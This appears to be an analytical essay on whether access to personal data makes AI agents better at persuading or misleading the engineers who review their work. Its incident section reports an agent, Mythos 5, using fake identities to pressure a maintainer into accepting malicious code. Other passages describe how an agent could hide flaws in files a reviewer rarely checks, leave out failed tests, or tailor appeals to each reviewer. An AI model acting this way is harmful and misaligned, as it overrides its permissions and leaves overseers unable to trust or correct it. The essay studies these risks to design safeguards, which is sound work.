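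The best-known case of an AI system changing a tester's mind dates from 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was checking whether the company's chatbot LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. Over many conversations, he came to believe it was sentient. He raised this with his managers, spoke to the press and published a transcript. Google replied that the evidence did not support his claim, placed him on leave and later dismissed him.

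Personal data seems to have played no part, except for what Lemoine told the chatbot himself. No public account suggests that LaMDA could read his emails or had a profile of him. But in the published transcript, he told it that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and it agreed. A chatbot that tends to agree with people could give that answer without knowing anything else about him.

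Google also stated that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of no one else who had made such claims. Lemoine attributed his conclusion to his religious beliefs. The case shows that a system without a profile of its overseers can have a very large effect on one of them, because people differ in what convinces them. It became famous because his reaction was so unusual, so it is weak evidence of how easily a typical tester would change their mind. There is also no sign that LaMDA had a goal of convincing him.

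### The attempt to persuade an open-source maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade someone to approve its work while AISI was testing how well several models could solve cybersecurity challenges. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

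In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the student, Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer about the code, and the agent had then tried to discredit Demir from a second account.

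Personal data may have played a part here. AISI states that the agent "researched the project's human maintainers", and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a passage from AISI's technical report that mentions "targeted emails". But AISI does not say in its incident report what the agent learned about the maintainers or whether it adapted its appeals to them, and "targeted" may mean only that the agent picked the recipients.

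The agent also relied on deception. It posed as other people, so the maintainer's position was closer to that of someone who receives a phishing email than to that of an engineer reviewing a request from her company's own agent. (In some simulated tests, models have used private facts to put pressure on a person, but that is coercion, not persuasion.)

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the models' safety filters. It is unsure whether Mythos 5 understood that the maintainers were real. Other models may behave similarly. Levy and colleagues report that AISI has since built a similar test with a simulated internet, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a comparable tendency to deceive users.

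One failed attempt is not enough to tell whether knowing more about the maintainers would have helped the agent. But the agent emailed both of the project's maintainers, so AISI could compare the messages in the test records to see whether the agent tailored them to what it had found out about each person.

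## Applying the findings to overseers

The conversation experiments give two very different estimates of what personal data adds: 0.43 points of agreement in the British study, and an odds ratio of about 1.49 in the debates with GPT-4. Both come from members of the public who had little at stake. An engineer who approves an agent's code changes might be easier or harder to persuade in general than these participants, and the agent might gain more or less from personal data about her. Some differences between overseers and the public raise one of these quantities and lower the other.

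### Expertise and duty

Knowing the subject seems to protect people a little. In the experiments with elite debaters, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. But those participants were still laypeople, and this finding is about AI's lead over humans, not how much personal data helps AI persuade.

Knowing about AI may not protect people from being persuaded by it. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who said they were more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less, yet were more likely to side with it against the experts. The researchers suggest that these participants may have overrated their ability to judge its advice. They also cite work that found people with lower scores on objective tests of AI literacy were more receptive to AI, so the self-ratings may partly reflect confidence.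 An engineer who uses coding agents every day would probably rate herself highly, but her confidence is poor evidence that she is hard to persuade.

It is less clear how expertise affects the gain from personal data. An expert can recognize a weak argument even when it is tailored to her. But experts also tend to judge by consistent criteria, and an agent could learn an engineer's criteria from her past reviews. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that followed people's own decision criteria made them agree more often with AI advice in two of three tasks. In another study they cite, people relied less on a model that imitated their social group's speech. Knowing that an engineer asked for a recovery plan in nine of her last ten reviews is probably more useful to an agent than knowing her age or personality.

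Professional duty should make overseers more careful. A wrong decision about the flood barrier had no consequences for participants, whereas an engineer may have to repair what she approves. According to the elaboration likelihood model, motivated readers pay more attention to the quality of an argument, so duty should make bad arguments less persuasive, whether tailored or generic. However, duty does not guarantee attention. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve almost all of its requests to take a single step, and many probably read little of what they approve. Duty is therefore likely to protect overseers more in large, unusual decisions than in routine ones.

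### Knowing that the persuader is an AI

Overseers know that they are dealing with an AI system and that it may be wrong, but this may not make them harder to persuade. Warnings about tailored adverts had little effect on ratings. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their initial view. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

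Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed or doubted that it could hold an opinion, so they saw little point in arguing with it. The effect may be weaker at work, where the engineer has more reason to object because a coding agent usually revises its plan when she does.

If it does occur there, it could also make personal data more useful. In the British conversations, people's replies probably gave the model much of the information that the extra data contained. An overseer who approves or refuses without discussion reveals much less, and her old messages could supply the missing information.

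### Repeated contact and richer records

A workplace agent can learn from each approval or refusal, but learning what works on one person takes a long time. Suppose an engineer approves 61% of plans when the agent makes one kind of request and 70% when it makes another, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.49. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the agent would need her answers to about 430 requests of each kind, which would take about eight months at five plans a day.

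The agent could collect the same number of answers from a hundred engineers in two days. Those answers would show what works on engineers in general and so improve the generic request. Repeated contact may therefore increase an agent's total persuasive power while reducing the share that comes from personal data.

If an engineer has already written that she wants a recovery plan, an agent with access to that record does not have to discover this by trial and error. Richer data should therefore increase the gain from personalisation, but the evidence for a large increase is weak. In the study of Reddit users, profiles drawn from hundreds of earlier comments did little to help models rank persuasive replies above unpersuasive ones.

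### Relying on the AI for the facts

Most participants in political experiments already knew something about the issues, but an engineer who approves a change of several thousand lines may know the change mainly through the agent's summary and the tests the agent chose to run.

The flood-barrier experiment is closer to this situation, because participants knew only what the experts and the assistant told them. The assistant turned many of them against the experts' budget, whether or not it referred to their backgrounds. It used only opinions, because the researchers gave it no factual claims to make. An agent that also supplies the facts could leave out a failed test. Because overseers depend on the AI for facts, there is strong reason to expect them to be easier to persuade than the public, even by an agent with no personal data.

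Personal data could also help an AI system mislead its overseers in a way that the persuasion experiments did not measure. An engineer's past reviews reveal what she checks and what she overlooks. If she reads every changed line of code but rarely opens the configuration files, an agent could deceive her by hiding a flaw in those files, without a better argument.

### From persuasion to approvals

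In an invented example, a reviewer receives only requests she should refuse. Without persuasion, she wrongly approves 5% of them. A good generic argument raises this to 13%, or 80 more errors per 1,000 requests. The table shows what happens if personal data adds 0.43 percentage points or multiplies the odds of approval by 1.49.

| Persuasion | One reviewer | Majority of three independent reviewers |
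|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Generic argument | 13.0% | 4.6% |
| With personal data, +0.43 points | 13.4% | 4.9% |
| With personal data, odds × 1.49 | 18.2% | 8.7% |

With one reviewer, personal data adds about 4 errors per 1,000 under the smaller estimate and 52 under the larger. The generic argument causes more errors than personal data adds under both estimates.

These figures are only an illustration, because an attitude shift is not an approval rate. Still, a rough conversion gives a similar result for the smaller estimate. Suppose the reviewer approves a request when her agreement passes a threshold, and her agreement follows a bell curve across requests with a standard deviation of 18 points. A shift of 9.4 points, the average in the British conversations, would raise her wrongful approvals from 5% to about 13%. Another 0.43 points would add about 5 errors per 1,000.

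The larger estimate is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 1.02 to 2.2, which in this example means between 2 and 117 further errors. Personal data would add more errors than the generic argument if the true odds ratio were above about 1.8.

### Three reviewers

If three reviewers judge each request independently and the majority decides, a flawed request passes only if at least two of them are wrong. The chance of this is 3p² − 2p³, where p is one reviewer's error rate. The generic argument adds 39 errors per 1,000 with a panel, compared with 80 with a single reviewer. On the larger estimate, personal data still adds 41 with a panel, compared with 52 with a single reviewer. The panel helps less against personal data because the chance of two reviewers being wrong together rises proportionally faster than each reviewer's own error rate.

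Reviewers who read the same request may not be independent, since an unusually convincing argument can mislead all of them. Suppose an agent has such an argument for one flawed request in ten, and each reviewer approves 85% of those requests and 5% of other flawed requests. Each reviewer's average error rate is still 13%, but the majority now approves 10.0% of flawed requests, more than twice the 4.6% in the table.

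A company could reduce this risk by choosing reviewers who care about different things. Suppose one cares about speed, one about reliability and one about cost. An argument that addresses a reviewer's concern raises that reviewer's error rate from 5% to 29%, and other arguments have no effect. If the agent sends all three the same argument, their average error rate is again 13%, but the majority approves only 3.0% of flawed requests.

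If the agent knows what each reviewer cares about and writes to them separately, each has an error rate of 29% and the majority approves 20.4%. Personal data is especially dangerous in this case because it removes the protection that the reviewers' differences gave. But an agent that can write at length might get a similar result by putting all three arguments into one message, if the reviewers read all of it.

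### What each safeguard can prevent

Limiting access to personal data prevents only the errors that depend on that data. With one reviewer, the smaller estimate is that persuasion adds 84 errors, 4 of which depend on personal data. The larger estimate is that it adds 132, of which 52 do.

Independent sources of fact, such as tests that the agent cannot edit and an automatic list of every file it has changed, can prevent errors of both kinds. Suppose such sources halve the effect of the generic argument, so that the reviewer wrongly approves 9% of flawed requests instead of 13%. If personal data then multiplies the odds of a wrong approval by 1.49, her error rate would be 12.8%, slightly better than the 13% she would have if the company withheld all personal data and changed nothing else. They also expose some lies, such as a false report that the tests passed, but help less with matters of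 judgement, such as whether a known risk is worth taking.

Limiting the length of an agent's requests should weaken generic persuasion, because AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. But the experiments with the largest gains from personal data also limited the model to a few sentences. A company that makes its agent write short requests therefore has more reason to restrict the agent's access to personal data.

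When several people review a request, the agent could be required to send them all the same text, so that it can't tailor the message to each person. It could still use personal data to find the argument most likely to persuade most of them, so a fixed form would be safer. The form might ask what the change does, which tests failed and how to undo it. Every reviewer would then see the recovery plan, whether or not the agent knew that one of them cared about outages. The reviewers should also decide before they see one another's answers, so that one mistaken approval does not influence the rest.

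Warnings are easy to add but seem to have little effect, and reminding reviewers that they are dealing with an AI could even make them argue less. Having them write down an objection before they approve anything might work better. In the debates with GPT-4, people tended to become more convinced of the side they had argued. Nobody seems to have tested this requirement with overseers, and it might also lead them to refuse good requests.

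Logging allows someone else to check for tailoring by comparing what the agent told different reviewers, and to trace a later failure to the request that caused it, though it does not make the agent's arguments less persuasive. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and to have AI search them for concerning behaviour by humans and AI systems. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* raises the possibility that a highly persuasive AI could also convince other AIs, in which case an automated check might fail along with the human one. The logs are also another store of personal data, so the agent whose messages they record should not be able to read them.

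### The cost of withholding data

An agent needs some of this information to do its job. Without access to the conversation about a bug, it may fix the wrong thing or miss a constraint that a colleague mentioned. It may also make a weaker legitimate case for its requests, because it cannot explain how a change affects the service that failed in the spring.

The same invented example can show when access to messages is worth the risk. Without access, 13% of flawed requests get through. With access, 13.4% or 18.2% do, depending on the estimate, but the agent may make fewer flawed requests. Access reduces the number of bad approvals if it helps the agent avoid more than about 3% of flaws on the smaller estimate, or about 29% on the larger. This calculation applies to honest mistakes. If an agent introduces flaws on purpose, more context may help it hide them.

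A company could give the agent partial access, letting it read the project's own conversation but not private messages or unrelated channels. It could also use a separate process to write the approval request, and give that process access only to the code change and the test results. The coding agent might still pass on what it had learned about the reviewer, for example in a code comment, but it would have fewer opportunities.

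There are good reasons to limit an agent's access to personal data even if the data doesn't make it more persuasive. Colleagues and guests may not have expected an agent to read what they wrote. An attacker who took over the agent could use the messages for blackmail or for phishing, where personal details seem to help a lot. Models also tend to become more sycophantic when they know more about a user. On the evidence so far, these are stronger reasons to limit access than the fear that an honest agent will become much better at arguing.

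### How European rules treat manipulation

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The definition in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) fits overseers well. It includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of "high-stakes decision-makers", which would presumably cover someone who decides whether to release a powerful model. It names personalised targeting as one of the means, and stresses conversations with several turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

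The code's appendix on evaluations requires developers to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including its access to tools. It does not explicitly require tests with personal data, but if a developer expects to sell a model as a workplace agent that can read Slack, a manipulation test without any messages would arguably not match that use.

Information from real use might help fill this gap. In July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office and companies that had signed the code discussed how such information could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

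The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. It could therefore apply to an agent that learned to exploit its reviewers because its developer trained it on their approvals. But a practice has to meet several conditions at once, and the threshold is high, so the ban probably does not cover an agent that merely adapts an honest request to its reader.

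### How developers treat it

Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A company representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that its new evaluations included human participants. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.

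Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which people use a model to influence others. It requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external releases, so an agent that persuaded Google's own engineers would not trigger them. A separate threshold may cover that case because it takes high-risk internal use into account. It applies when a model has enough situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

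OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages the most serious risks. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who called this a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher thought the decision reasonable, since the risk is hard to test before release and less clearly defined than help with a biological attack. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes OpenAI for seeing the harms of persuasion as ordinary and reversible, and predicts that they will not remain so.

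OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations, covers manipulation again. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and sets risk levels for the other three categories but not for manipulation. Its examples are influence operations and election interference, and it considers monitoring after release a better response than testing beforehand. Such monitoring may find a network of fake accounts, but an argument that misleads one engineer looks much like any other request for approval. OpenAI comes closer to the problem of misled overseers in its loss of control category, where one example is a model that can insert hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review.

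Anthropic addresses overseers most directly. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes misaligned AI systems inside AI companies that could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence used to judge their safety. The company recommends that developers gather evidence that their models are not prone to deceiving or manipulating users. According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic covers harmful manipulation as a risk category in the separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

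These descriptions include no test that compares a model's persuasive power with and without personal data. Google DeepMind (2026) comes closest, because it randomly assigns people to an AI with explicit instructions to steer them, an AI without such explicit instructions, or a baseline without AI. The researchers could measure the gain from personal data by adding a group in which the AI also has information about the participant.

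A company could run a similar test on its own reviewers, with their consent, by planting flawed changes among an agent's real requests. The agent would have access to a reviewer's messages for half of the planted changes, chosen at random. The company would need about 760 planted changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful approvals from 13% to 18.2%, and about 97,000 in each half to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 13.4%.
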